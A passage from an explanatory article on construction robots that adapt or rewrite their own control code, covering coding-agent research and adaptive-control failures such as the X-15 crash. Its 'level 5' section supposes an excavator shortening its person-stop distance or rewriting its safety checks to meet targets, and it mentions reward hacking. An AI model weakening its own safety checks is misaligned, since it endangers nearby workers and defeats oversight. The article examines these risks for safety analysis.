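# Keeping robots safe when they rewrite their own control code on construction sites and in unknown environments

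## Why robots on building sites need to adapt

A construction robot is a machine that digs, drills, lifts or builds under the control of software. Its controller is the part of that software that turns sensor readings into commands for motors or hydraulic valves. On most robots, the controller stays the same until engineers install a new version. A fixed controller is hard to design for building sites because soil, materials, layout and people differ from site to site and from day to day, and no designer can foresee all of these differences. Researchers and companies have therefore begun to build robots that change their own behaviour during use. Such a change is an adaptation, whether the robot adjusts one number or writes new code. An adaptation is also a self-modification if the robot changes its own program and not only the numbers in it.

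People judge a machine's safety largely by testing it, and a robot that adapts after the test is no longer quite the machine they tested. How much this matters depends on which part of the robot changes.

### The control loop of an excavator

A robotics group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, has fitted a 12-ton excavator with sensors, computers and electrically operated valves. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to lift boulders out of the ground with an ordinary digging bucket. The system shows each stage of the loop.

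A laser scanner (LiDAR) and a stereo camera on the cab scan the ground, inertial sensors on the arm measure its angles, and pressure readings from the hydraulic cylinders show how hard the soil resists. In the estimation step, a person clicks on the target rock in the camera image, an image model tracks it from there, and the software keeps just 20 laser points to represent it. Six times a second, a neural network called a policy takes in those points and the state of the arm and outputs five speeds, one each for the turning cab, the boom, the stick, the stick's telescopic extension and the bucket. Simpler controllers convert each speed into an electric current for a valve, the arm moves, and the sensors take new readings.

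Those simpler controllers are of a type called PID, which is the textbook case of feedback. A PID controller compares the speed it should reach with the speed it measures, and computes its command u from the error e:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The three gains (Kp, Ki and Kd) set how strongly the command responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. If the bucket runs into clay and slows down, the error grows and the controller opens the valve further, without needing any information about the clay.

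A whole job needs planning above this loop. In *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning*, Terenzi and Hutter (2023) had the same type of machine dig a pit of 11.6 by 15.6 metres, one metre deep. One planner chose the excavator's positions and their order so that it would not trap itself. Another chose where to dig and dump around each position, and a third chose the path of each scoop. The machine moved about 300 tons in half a working day, at roughly 30 seconds per digging cycle, which the researchers judged comparable to a human operator's performance.

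### A factory cell and a building site

In a typical factory cell, a robot arm is bolted to the floor, parts arrive in the same place every time, and a fence keeps people out, so engineers can test the robot in roughly the conditions in which it will work. Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026), in *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*, contrast this with building sites, where conditions change constantly and unplanned obstacles appear. 中村 (2026), in *フィジカルAIは、重機にも宿る*, notes that during excavation the soil may be hard or soft, the ground may slope, people and other machines move close by, and pipes or cables may be buried. For indoor work, Rossini, Romiti and colleagues (2025), in *CONCERT*, list workspaces that each demand a different reach and strength, scattered materials, and heavy tasks that a robot must do beside human workers.

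Soil alone can defeat a good controller. Osa, Osajima and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adaptive Policies for Autonomous Excavation Under Various Soil Conditions*, point out that the best plan for digging an area differs significantly from one soil to another. Grütter and colleagues put a number on this when they took an earlier ETH digging policy, made for scooping up loose soil, and tried it on boulders in simulation. In soft soil it picked up 86% of the small rocks. In hard soil it picked up 4%, because the bucket did not get deep enough and the rocks slid along the surface instead of going in. (The soft soil in these simulations had no cohesion, the internal stickiness that holds soil together, and the hard soil had a cohesion of 105,000 pascals.)

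Mistakes on a site can also harm people. The US construction industry recorded 1,075 workplace deaths in 2023, the most of any sector, according to figures cited by Atibila and colleagues. Robots did not cause those deaths, but the number gives an idea of how hazardous construction sites already are.

Underground mines pose a similar difficulty. *Towards Controlling Bucket Fill Factor in Robotic Excavation* describes full-scale trials of a robotic loader with a 14-tonne capacity, digging into a pile of broken rock. The bucket filled more at higher throttle settings and less at higher target bucket speeds. The paper proposes that the loader learn the right settings over successive digs. A survey cannot supply them beforehand, because how a rock pile resists the bucket only becomes clear during digging.

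### How far a fixed program can go

The best published excavation results come from controllers that keep the same program when the ground changes, so a robot does not need to change its program every time.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation*, Egli, Terenzi and Hutter (2024) trained a digging policy entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. They varied the simulated soil widely so that the policy had to handle many conditions. On a real 12-ton excavator, it adjusted its digging to many soils without any information about their properties, avoided stalling the machine, and performed competitively with a professional operator.

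Grütter and colleagues trained their boulder policy on about eight years of simulated experience, gathered on many machines in parallel. In soft soil the policy digs straight in, while in hard soil it drags the bucket along the surface, on a horizontal path about 40% longer. It learned to respond differently to high and low resistance in the arm, so it produces both behaviors without anyone having programmed them.

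The network in such a controller does not change, so it will respond the same way tomorrow as it did today to the same soil and rock, even if that response failed. Researchers call these controllers soil-adaptive, and they are adaptive in the everyday sense of the word.

Over 40 real trials, the boulder policy succeeded in 70% and a human operator in 83%, a gap of about five rocks, which is too few to say much about the exact difference. Most failures came from perception. The system lost track of small rocks when they disappeared behind the bucket, or the laser picked up only the exposed part of a half-buried rock. Soil also gradually filled the bucket and left no room for the rock, an effect missing from the simulation. The human operator remembered where a hidden rock was and repositioned for a cleaner approach when debris piled up, while the policy struggled to recover in such conditions.

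This could be an argument for robots that learn on site, or for better tracking and a better simulator followed by a new version of the policy, which is closer to what Grütter and colleagues suggest. Both readings seem reasonable for failures that engineers can study afterwards. The argument for on-site learning is the stronger one when the machine has to finish the job before any engineer has looked at the problem.

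Plans can also change while the software that makes them stays the same. In *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2023), an excavator built walls from irregular stones and rubble. It picked up and scanned each stone, and a planning algorithm worked out where in the wall the stone would sit stably. The excavator completed a freestanding wall 10 metres long and 4 metres high and a permanent retaining wall 65.5 metres long and 6 metres high, next to 665 square metres of terraces that robots had shaped. *High-Accuracy Autonomous Excavation Of Free-Form Shapes* describes another ETH project, which produced a curved embankment 20 metres long. Two thirds of the way through, the design changed so that the volume of soil dug out would again match the volume needed.

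### Five levels of adaptation

A robot adapts, in the strict sense, when it keeps something from its experience or changes how it will act from then on. It is useful to sort adaptations by what the robot changes.

At **level 1, estimated parameters**, the program stays the same and the robot updates a number that describes the ground or its own body. *Soil-Adaptive Autonomous Excavation*, by Yajima, Katsuma and colleagues, describes a system that estimates soil density on site from how much the soil swells when dug, then searches for a digging path to suit. In field experiments in soft soil, this was 27.7% more efficient than digging with fixed parameters. The CONCERT robot of Rossini and colleagues, which workers assemble from interchangeable modules, reads data stored in each module and updates its model of its own shape and weight. Workers can rebuild it and have it running in under ten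 minutes. The mine loader's settings would also belong at this level. Engineers know what such a number means, so they can set a sensible range for it.

**Level 2: learned weights.** A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and the robot can keep training them while it works. An excavator could use the results of the morning's scoops to alter its digging policy for the afternoon. In one experiment with continued training, a network that had learned to load medium-coarse gravel then trained on coarser cobble gravel, and after 40 loadings it filled the bucket five to ten percent better. Setting a range for each weight is little help here. The boulder policy has 65,536 weights between its two 256-unit layers alone, and none of them represents anything as definite as soil density.

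**Level 3: prewritten behaviours.** Engineers supply several controllers and the robot selects among them. In *From Target Selection to Digging*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a scaled-down hydraulic excavator with a scheduler that switches between a policy for moving the bucket, another for digging and a fixed routine for dumping. The digging policy, which learned from 104 human demonstrations, collected 6.52 kilograms per cycle, compared with 2.68 for a fixed digging motion. Its weights stayed frozen throughout, and all the tests used one type of soil. This is a limited example of level 3 because the scheduler follows the stages of the work in a set order. A fuller example would choose between a clay routine and a gravel routine based on sensor readings from the bucket. In both cases, engineers can test every behaviour and every switch between behaviours because the list is finite.

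**Level 4: new control code.** Suppose an excavator keeps losing small rocks behind its bucket, as the ETH machine did. A coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs) could write a routine that makes the excavator draw its arm back, look again and approach from the side. The excavator could then install this routine, which no engineer would have tested because it did not exist before the problem came up.

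**At level 5, a robot changes its own safety checks.** For example, an excavator may be programmed to stop whenever a person comes within a set distance. If these stops keep it from meeting its digging target, it could shorten the distance or rewrite the software that recognises people. Changing a single number might be dangerous, so the amount of code a robot changes is a poor guide to the risk. A bad change at level 5 may remove the stop function, which still applies to a bad digging routine at level 4.

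Levels 1 and 3 are in use on real machines, mostly in research. Liebherr sells an option for mining excavators, the *Bucket Filling Assistant*, that comes close to level 3. It changes how the arm responds to the operator's controls when it senses that the bucket is starting to stall. Level 2 exists in experiments, and companies sometimes hint at it. Nothing published on the commercial excavators described below indicates that they write their own control code or alter their own safety checks. The evidence for level 4 comes mostly from simulation, tabletop arms and household robots. Atibila and colleagues reviewed 214 articles from 2010 to 2025 and also found research concentrated at the lower end of their scale, with most construction robots under human supervision and adapting very little on their own. Their scale measures how people and robots share work, so it does not match these five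 levels.

### Commercial machines in late 2026

The clearest change in 2026 was that some excavators began working without an operator in the cab. In August Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company that retrofits existing excavators, announced that its machines were working fully autonomously on three customer projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada, a large earthwork site in Texas and a civil works project with Zachry Construction. Obando (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*, also reported that the cabs were empty. A human supervisor still oversees the work and can intervene, according to Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras*. Bedrock says that its excavators need no barriers around them and stop automatically if a person gets too close.

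Gravis Robotics, which grew out of ETH Zurich, also retrofits existing machines but focuses more on helping the operator. Its chief executive, Ryan Luke Johns, first author of the stone-wall paper, says in Moneycab's *Gravis Robotics wird zum neuesten Einhorn Europas* that the aim is to let one operator run several machines, not to push operators out. The company claims productivity gains of up to 30% over manual work and deployments on four continents, according to Stanciuc's *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank* (2026). Its system uses readings of engine load and hydraulic resistance as well as cameras and laser scanners. The company calls this "online learning and control" and says it lets machines "feel the soil" and adjust in real time, according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026).

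Such phrases don't specify where the learning happens. A company can collect data from its machines, train a new version of the software at its offices, test it, and send it to every machine. All the machines then run the same fixed program until the next update. Or the software can learn on the machine itself, in which case an excavator may behave differently in the afternoon than it did in the morning, and two excavators that were identical when they left the workshop may behave differently from each other within a week.

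Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* promises capabilities that "improve continuously", based on tens of thousands of hours in the field. That could be true even if the system learned only between releases. Gravis's wording sounds more like learning on the machine, but a fixed policy that responds to hydraulic pressure, like ETH's, would also adjust to the soil in real time. Stanciuc reports that Gravis trains its models heavily in simulation, which makes a fixed policy at least as likely. Someone watching the bucket could not tell which kind of system was running, but if the machine learns as it works, last month's tests may no longer describe how it behaves.

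### Evidence about a fixed program

Bedrock argues that its excavators are ready because it has tested them for a year on active sites under human supervision. Most safety approval works in a similar way, both in law and in company practice. People gather evidence about a particular program and then approve that program for use.

If a machine works n hours without a serious accident, and those hours are independent and typical of its future work, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its serious accident rate is below roughly 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours would therefore take about 30,000 such hours. Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver* reports that a driverless roller compacted soil at an airport in Austin for 30 days with no accidents, according to the contractor. At eight hours a day, that record would only rule out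 rates above about one accident in 80 hours.

Those hours count only for the program that was running at the time. If the robot changes the program, strictly speaking n goes back to zero, unless someone can show that the change makes no difference to safety or that the earlier tests already covered it. For level 1, engineers can often show this by testing the controller across the whole range that a soil estimate may take. For level 3, they can test every behaviour on the list. Retrained weights and newly written code have no such range or list to test, and a robot that alters its own checks may undo what the earlier evidence relied on.

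Forbidding all changes to the controller does not make the evidence reliable either, because the calculation also assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. If a frozen controller has only ever dug sand, its record is little evidence of how it will perform in clay. On unfamiliar ground, the operator therefore has to choose between a program with a good record under other conditions and one that may suit the present conditions better but has hardly any record.

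## How robots rewrite their own control code

Engineers write most robot programs, but since 2022 researchers have also used language models to write them. A language model is a neural network that generates text, including code, in response to other text. Given a description of the job and a list of the functions available on the robot, it can write code for the robot to run.

In the early systems, the model wrote a program once and was not involved after that. By 2026, coding agents were reading the images and logs from a failed attempt and writing a new controller for the next one, which is level 4 adaptation.

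### A program written once

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early example from Google's robotics group, uses a language model to turn everyday commands into short Python programs. The prompt names the robot's functions, such as those for finding an object in the camera image and setting the robot's velocity. It also contains a few sample commands, each followed by the code that carries it out. A person adds a new command, and the model writes the code for it.

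Given a command to move right until the robot sees an apple, the model writes a loop that keeps the robot moving right while the object detector finds no apple. When the next command is to do it again faster, to the left and with a banana, the model reverses the direction and doubles the speed, although it was given no number for "faster". If the new code calls a missing function, the software prompts the model to write that function too.

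In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls on a table, these programs completed 97% of multi-step jobs when the prompt contained similar commands. With unfamiliar commands and objects, they completed 80% of the multi-step jobs and 62% of the jobs that required precise spatial reasoning. The group also ran programs on real arms and on a mobile robot in a kitchen, but did not count successes there.

Before running a program, the software rejects it if it imports other code, uses certain protected names or calls either of two Python commands that run arbitrary text as code. These checks protect the computer, but a program that drove the gripper into the table would pass all of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell beforehand whether a program is correct. The finished program can react to what the camera shows, as the apple loop does, but if it fails, the system does not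 write a new one.

### Repairing a program partway through a job

A robot that has done half of a job often cannot start again from the beginning. *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas, 2024) addresses this problem with RoboRepair, a system for service robots. A language model writes a simple program that assumes nothing will go wrong. While the program runs, the software keeps a trace of the rooms the robot has visited, the objects it saw, the questions it asked and whatever it is carrying. If a function reports an error or a person interrupts, the program stops. The model then receives the task, the old program, the trace and the error or interruption, and writes a recovery program for the rest of the job.

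In one example, the robot collects expense reports from offices and takes them to the mail room. It has delivered John's report and picked up Danny's when Danny interrupts to say he will send his later. The recovery program has the robot put down Danny's report and continue to the offices it hasn't visited.

On eleven simulated tasks, RoboRepair succeeded in 57% of attempts and a comparison system in 16%. Much of the gap arose because the comparison system could not take in interruptions, which occurred in eight of the tasks. RoboRepair also failed to correct some mistakes. When the task was to fetch coffee, both the original program and the recovery programs sent the robot to a room called "coffee machine", which did not exist.

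A more serious limitation of RoboRepair for machines that can hurt someone is that it starts a repair only after an error message or an interruption. A robot that is doing the wrong thing without triggering either will carry on. Schlesinger and colleagues also warn that generated code could make a robot endanger a person.

### A new controller after every trial

Engineers wrote the functions that produce most of the movement in these programs. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) had a coding agent write the whole controller, down to the individual movement commands. The controller is a Python class, which groups data with the functions that use it. It needs one function that prepares for a new attempt and another that takes the latest measurements and returns the next movement. The agent decides everything else, including how to find an object in the camera image.

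The **fast loop** runs during an attempt, or trial. At each time step, the vision code uses a colour and depth image to locate the object and the gripper, and the controller computes a small displacement of the gripper. The arm then moves, and the camera takes the next image. A trial can last 1,000 steps, and the language model is not used in any of them.

The **slow loop** runs after the trial. The software saves the score, the number of steps, a log of the controller's phases (reach, descend, grasp, lift), the closest distance between gripper and object, and a few images. The agent reads this data, the records of earlier trials and the controller's source code. Before writing any code, it must state what mainly went wrong, whether the cause lies in the vision code, the control logic or a parameter, and which single change would help most. It then writes a new class, under instructions to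 fix the fault and leave the rest of the structure alone.

Next, a compilation sandbox loads the new class in an isolated part of the program. If the code does not compile, lacks a required function or crashes on loading, the robot goes back to the last working version. If the class loads, it controls the next trial, but the software changes any displacement outside the range from −2 to 2, and any gripper command outside −1 to 1, to the nearest limit. If the code crashes during a step, the robot receives a command of zero and does not move.

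These protections catch only some failures. The sandbox checks that the code runs, but this gives little information about how the arm will move. The system does not return to the last working version if a new controller loads properly but performs worse than the previous one. The clamps limit the size of each step, but many small steps can still push a gripper into a table.

Kumar tested the method in simulation with a model of a common industrial arm and a single camera. The agent was Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic.

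- **Lifting a cube** took three calls to the model and reached 100%. In the first trial the arm never got as far as descending, because the vision code misjudged depth by 2.5 centimetres. In the second, the gripper pressed down on the cube while closing, so the agent had it hold still.
- **Putting a can in a bin** took two calls and also reached 100%. The vision code was looking for a silver can, but the simulator drew it red. The agent's next version averaged the positions of all red pixels, including those of a small marker on the bin, which pulled the arm to the wrong side. The agent then had the code use only the largest red patch.
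- **Stacking one cube on another** reached 91% after 20 versions.

The perfect scores come from few repeats with random starting positions, four for the cube and 20 for the can. With 95% confidence, 20 successes out of 20 rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and four out of four rule out only rates above about 53%. The results also depended heavily on the agent. When Kumar gave the same tasks to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT 5.3, it solved none of them in the same number of rounds.

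### A reversed sign

The stacking task shows what rewriting code can do that adjusting numbers cannot. The arm had to place the upper cube within about two centimetres of its target, and the first seven versions of the controller failed. The agent kept changing how the arm moved. It then noticed that the cube consistently ended up five to eight centimetres from the target, more than any change in movement could explain, and turned to the vision code.

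To locate a cube, the code has to convert a pixel into a point in space. Suppose the cube appears in row v of the image, at depth d. With c as the middle row and f as the camera's focal length in pixels, the cube's offset along the camera's vertical axis is

y = (v − c) · d / f

The sign depends on how the image numbers its rows. Much software counts them from the top, so v grows downwards, and code that measures height upwards needs a minus sign in front:

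y = −(v − c) · d / f

The agent's code contained the minus sign, but this simulator counts rows from the bottom, so the code mirrored every cube about the middle of the image. A cube three centimetres above the centre line appeared three centimetres below it, an error of six centimetres. Deleting the minus sign removes the error, but adding a fixed correction cannot, because the error is always twice the true offset and changes direction when the cube crosses the centre line.

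With that change, success rose from 0% to 33%. The agent then found and fixed a related mistake in converting camera coordinates into positions in the room, which raised success to 45%, and further calibration raised it to 70%. Adjusting how the arm descended and withdrew brought it to about 75%. Correcting the approach for each cube separately raised it to 83%, and holding the lower cube's estimated position fixed once placement began raised it to 91%.

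An engineer could have found the same mistake, and correcting a sign error is among the easiest code changes to review. With the agent, though, no engineer would need to be present at a remote site. However, the agent also changed the robot's vision code while trying to fix its movement, and on a larger machine other functions might depend on that code.

### A fault that the agent could name but not fix

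In the remaining 9% of stacking failures, the gripper's fingers touched the lower cube on the way down and pushed it aside. The images showed this, but the log showed every phase as complete because the arm had grasped the upper cube, lifted it, lined it up, lowered it, let go and withdrawn.

The agent identified this contact correctly but never found a way to avoid it. Kumar suggests that a steeper descent, a release from slightly higher up or a gentle sideways nudge would probably have worked, but the agent tried none of these before the experiment ended. It kept improving one way of placing the cube, and nothing in the method led it to try another.

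A convincing explanation of a failure is therefore weak evidence that the next version will work. If a robot on a construction site reached the same point, it would have a faulty controller and a correct description of the fault, and someone would have to decide whether to keep using the controller.

### Why the model works between trials

A moving arm needs new commands at regular, short intervals. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents improved the controllers of real robot arms. The policies issue a target 30 times a second, or every 33 milliseconds, and simpler controllers in the joints follow it at 100 steps a second, or one every 10 milliseconds. Even the boulder policy on the ETH excavator, which produces six outputs a second, has only about 170 milliseconds for each. A large language model typically takes seconds or minutes to study a set of images and write a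 program, and both the time and the answer vary from one call to the next.

Another reason, according to Kumar, is that one image shows little about why a grasp failed, while the record of a whole trial can reveal a pattern.

Some researchers put the language model inside the control loop. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, had language models choose control actions directly and found that they could produce workable control from a prompt alone. This approach is easier to use when the process changes slowly enough to wait for the model's answer. For robot arms, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDuo*, judge that having one large model generate every action is too slow for the control rate that physical robots require.

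Keeping the model in the slow loop also helps with safety evidence, because the program does not change during a trial and each trial can be traced to one version. However, an agent that rewrites the controller after each trial may never run any version long enough to gather much evidence about it.

### Rewriting the reward

A language model can also change a robot's behaviour without writing the controller. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes the reward used in reinforcement learning. The model reads the code of a simulated environment and writes 16 candidate rewards. The software trains a policy with each candidate that runs without error, picks the best one and summarises how each part of its score changed during training. The model uses this summary to write 16 more. Each search has five such rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of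 up to 400 candidates.

Eureka's rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten types of robot. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly when it was trained with Eureka's rewards on gradually harder tasks.

Each candidate reward needs its own training run, so this method is much slower than replacing a controller after a trial. It is practical mainly in a simulator that runs many copies of the robot at once, and it offers little to a robot that gets stuck on site during a shift. People can read the reward, which in one example adds points for turning an object towards the right orientation and subtracts points for turning it too fast. However, the policy's behaviour is still hidden in its weights, and a policy can earn a high score in ways that the reward's author did not intend. For excavators, the method would fit the way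 ETH trains its digging policies in simulation, with engineers testing the result before it reaches a machine.

### Growing a library of skills

Act-Observe-Rewrite improves one controller for one task. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed in work led by the chip company NVIDIA, that carries repairs over to other tasks. Its agents write programs that call fixed functions for perception, planning and movement. The software records each call's inputs and result, along with images from just before and after the call, so an agent can see which step failed.

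In one simulated household task, a robot saw a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to drive up to it. The record showed that the camera had located the radio correctly, but the route planner rejected the destination because it was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, inside the margin for avoiding collisions. The agent wrote a routine that tries approaching from several directions until one is clear. The system stored the idea for use in other tasks.

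In this field, "skill" can mean either a finished routine that other programs call or advice on how to write one (*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, 2026). ASPIRE's skills are mostly advice. Each describes the signs of a failure, how to fix it and when the fix applies, sometimes with a sketch of the code. An agent that looks up a skill still has to write its own program, which may contain new mistakes.

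A skill enters the library only after a second agent has used it to reproduce the success on the original task. The system does not repeat this check later, and Lu and colleagues warn that some skills may become outdated or mislead an agent on a new task. RoboRSI (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confines each repair to the skill that caused the failure and tests the repair before releasing it.

In simulation, ASPIRE averaged 99% success across 80 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. On one group of these tasks, success ranged from 15% to 99% depending on the model. The stronger models also produced methods of their own. To get a book under a low shelf, a human demonstrator tilted it and slid it in. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of trials. A site manager might want to know beforehand if a robot is going to move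 a stack of plasterboard this way.

An agent programming a real two-armed robot also received three skills from simulation. The robot put a bowl on a plate in 20 out of 20 trials with or without the skill. With the skills, it lifted a drinks can in 19 trials rather than 13 and opened or pushed a drawer in 11 rather than none. The agent also needed far less text, about a tenth as much for the can.

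In another experiment on that robot, an agent solved a Rubik's Cube by calling movement functions one after another and writing down what it learned. Its first attempt averaged about 17 minutes per turn and ended with the cube unsolved. By the third attempt, it averaged about three minutes per turn. Here the model ran during the task, but the movement functions controlled the motors, and the robot could wait for the model between movements.

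People can read both the skills and the programs, although the library takes longer to review as it grows. An ASPIRE agent can combine the fixed functions in new ways, but it cannot create a kind of movement that they do not allow. Lu and colleagues see this as both a safeguard and a restriction.

### Rewriting the training code

The agents in ENPIRE could write a controller directly or change the code that trains one. The difference matters because a policy that grasps more reliably is no better at editing a training script, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes. The ability to improve comes from the agent that edits the code.

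Xiao and colleagues divided the work into two stages. In the first, agents wrote the limits on the robot's movements, the test for success and the routine that resets the scene. People assessed the results, and the researchers then froze these parts of the software. In the second stage, the agents could change other parts and tested training methods on real arms without human help. If an arm left its permitted range, the trial counted as a failure and the scene reset itself. Because the gripper's force was capped, a bad contact ended in a stall without damaging anything.

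One task was to insert pins into holes four millimetres across. In these experiments, a trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight tries. A single robot and its agent took more than an hour and a half to succeed in nearly every trial, while eight robots, whose agents copied good ideas from each other, took about 40 minutes. The agents then wrote a summary of what had worked, which other agents used to learn to seat a graphics card in its socket.

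In the same experiments, three coding agents wrote programs to push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on real arms. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to friction, contact and other conditions that vary between trials and between robots. Act-Observe-Rewrite has run only in simulation, so its success rates may also be lower on a real arm.

Producing new behaviour this way takes hours. A person can read the training code to see what the agent changed, but if the result is a neural network, they can't read the network itself.

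### Calling a frozen policy from code

In RoboDuo, the agent writes a program that selects which of two trained policies controls the robot. Both are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and their weights don't change during use. One policy performs whole tasks, and the other performs short steps such as grasping a named object or pulling open a drawer.

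The program first runs the whole-task policy. A separate model then checks the scene to determine whether the job is done. If it isn't, the program uses the other policy to carry out a list of short steps, with up to three attempts at each. The agent writes this program once, at the start of the task, so the new behaviour is available as soon as the program is ready, without training.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that arranged fruit in three layouts, and the success rate rose from 36.7% to 53.3%. In a set of long simulated tasks, one policy improved from 87.4% to 91.6% and another from 93.6% to 96.2%.

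The program is easy to read, but it specifies little of what the robot does. The movements come from the policies, and the decision to start a recovery comes from the model that assesses the scene. If that model classifies a failed job as finished, the program stops. Engineers can test both policies in advance, though. This puts RoboDuo close to level 3, where the agent chooses the order of prewritten behaviours.

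### From tabletop arms to construction machines

The 2026 survey *Weights or Skills?* lists 30 systems that write robot code. It places *Code as Policies* at its lowest level and ASPIRE at its highest, but credits even ASPIRE with only partial self-improvement. No research preprint appears to test a language model that writes or rewrites the control code of an excavator or other construction machine. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them, and trade journals or news reports may describe some.

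The software interface does not seem to prevent an agent from writing control code for an excavator. The agent could write a Python class that outputs the same five speeds as the boulder policy on the ETH excavator. It could also write the scheduler for a machine like the small excavator of Zhao and colleagues.

Repeated trials would be harder to arrange on a construction site. A robot arm can pull a pin out of its hole and start again from almost the same position, but an excavator removes the soil it practises on. If version 12 of the code digs better than version 11, the cause may be the new code or softer ground, and it takes many more trials to find out which. Failed trials were also less dangerous with the arms in ENPIRE, because a weak gripper with a force limit does little damage. Many of the bad versions that an agent learns from would be unacceptable on a 12-ton machine near people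 or buried pipes.

An agent could do most of this learning in a simulator and bring only the finished controller to the site, but it would then depend on the simulator modeling the soil accurately. The simulator used for the boulder policy left out how soil gradually fills the bucket, so a coding agent working in it would have had no failed trials to reveal the problem.

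## How adaptive and rewritten controllers fail

A machine that adapts can become unsafe even when engineers chose and understood every setting it is allowed to change. The best-documented case is an aircraft whose control system adjusted its own settings. Recent experiments with coding agents show a different problem, in which the robot moves smoothly but still hits something.

### The X-15 crash

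The X-15 was an American rocket plane that launched from a B-52 bomber at about 14 kilometres and could climb above 100 kilometres, where there is almost no air. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down, so no single control setting suited the whole flight. One of the three X-15s therefore had a control system that adjusted itself. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how that system performed over 65 flights.

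The system multiplied the difference between the rotation rate the pilot commanded and the rate it measured by a gain to decide how far to move the tail surfaces. Pitch, roll and yaw each had their own gain. With a high gain, the aircraft follows commands closely, but above a critical value each correction overshoots by more than the last and the surfaces swing back and forth. The critical value changed with air density, so the system had to search for it by raising the gain until the surfaces began to tremble slightly, then adjusting it to keep the trembling below a preset size. This is level 1 adaptation of three gains, each with an upper and a lower limit.

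Pilots preferred this aircraft to the two with fixed gains for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. Over 65 flights, only two lasting faults affected the system's performance.

The method used the trembling to judge how close the gain was to its critical value, but the trembling was sometimes an unreliable sign. Play in the mechanical linkage could keep the gain at its maximum during re-entry after the air had become too dense for so high a gain. Large commands from the pilot could overload the electronics and mask the trembling, so that the gain rose when it should have fallen. Electrical noise could lower the gain when the aircraft needed it to be high.

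If the gain was too high, the oscillation could grow until the control surfaces were moving at 26 degrees a second, the fastest their hydraulics allowed. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave the pilot with no control over roll. NASA records two flights on which this happened briefly.

On 15 November 1967, one minute after Major Michael Adams's aircraft was released, the motor of an experiment on board began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Warning lights came on and the nose drifted to the right. Adams switched to a separate stick for the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, but evidence suggests he forgot to disengage the adaptive system. The aircraft went into a spin on the way down and, after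 three turns, came out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues trace the start of this accident to an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions, not to the adaptive system. They think the aircraft could very likely have recovered if ground controllers had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they attribute the break-up to the oscillating surfaces, and conclude that disengaging the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation. NASA's 1971 account differs slightly, describing a system that could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, which persisted until the forces exceeded what the structure could bear.

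*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the original controller. With the electrical fault represented as an 80% loss of effect on one tail surface, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and dived. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the manoeuvre. This controller calculates how much of the error is due to the surfaces having reached their limits, and does not adapt to that part. The paper concludes that such a controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, which is a lot to infer from a simulation that did not reproduce the recovery from the spin.

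*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. A single accident is little evidence of how often such systems fail, but the mechanism could occur in other machines. An excavator's joints also have play, its valves can open only so fast, and on many models several joints share the flow from the same pumps. If its controller tuned its gains by measuring small oscillations, the gains could rise too far for the same reasons.

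### How a gain drifts

Engineers had built the X-15 system largely from experience. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had adaptation rules with mathematical proofs of stability. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these rules could also make a machine unstable, because the proofs assumed more knowledge of the machine than anyone has.

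The rules compare the machine's measured output with that of a reference model, which calculates how the machine ought to respond. The difference is the error e. In a simple version, the gain k changes at the rate

dk/dt = −γ · e · w

Here w is the signal that the gain multiplies, such as the measured output, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the output is positive and too high, e and w are both positive and the gain falls. If the output is too low, the gain rises. The gain stops changing when the error is zero.

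The rule responds in the same way to errors that have nothing to do with the gain. Suppose an engine shakes the machine at a frequency ω. The vibration shows up in the measured output, so it enters both e and w:

e = a · sin(ωt)

w = b + c · sin(ωt)

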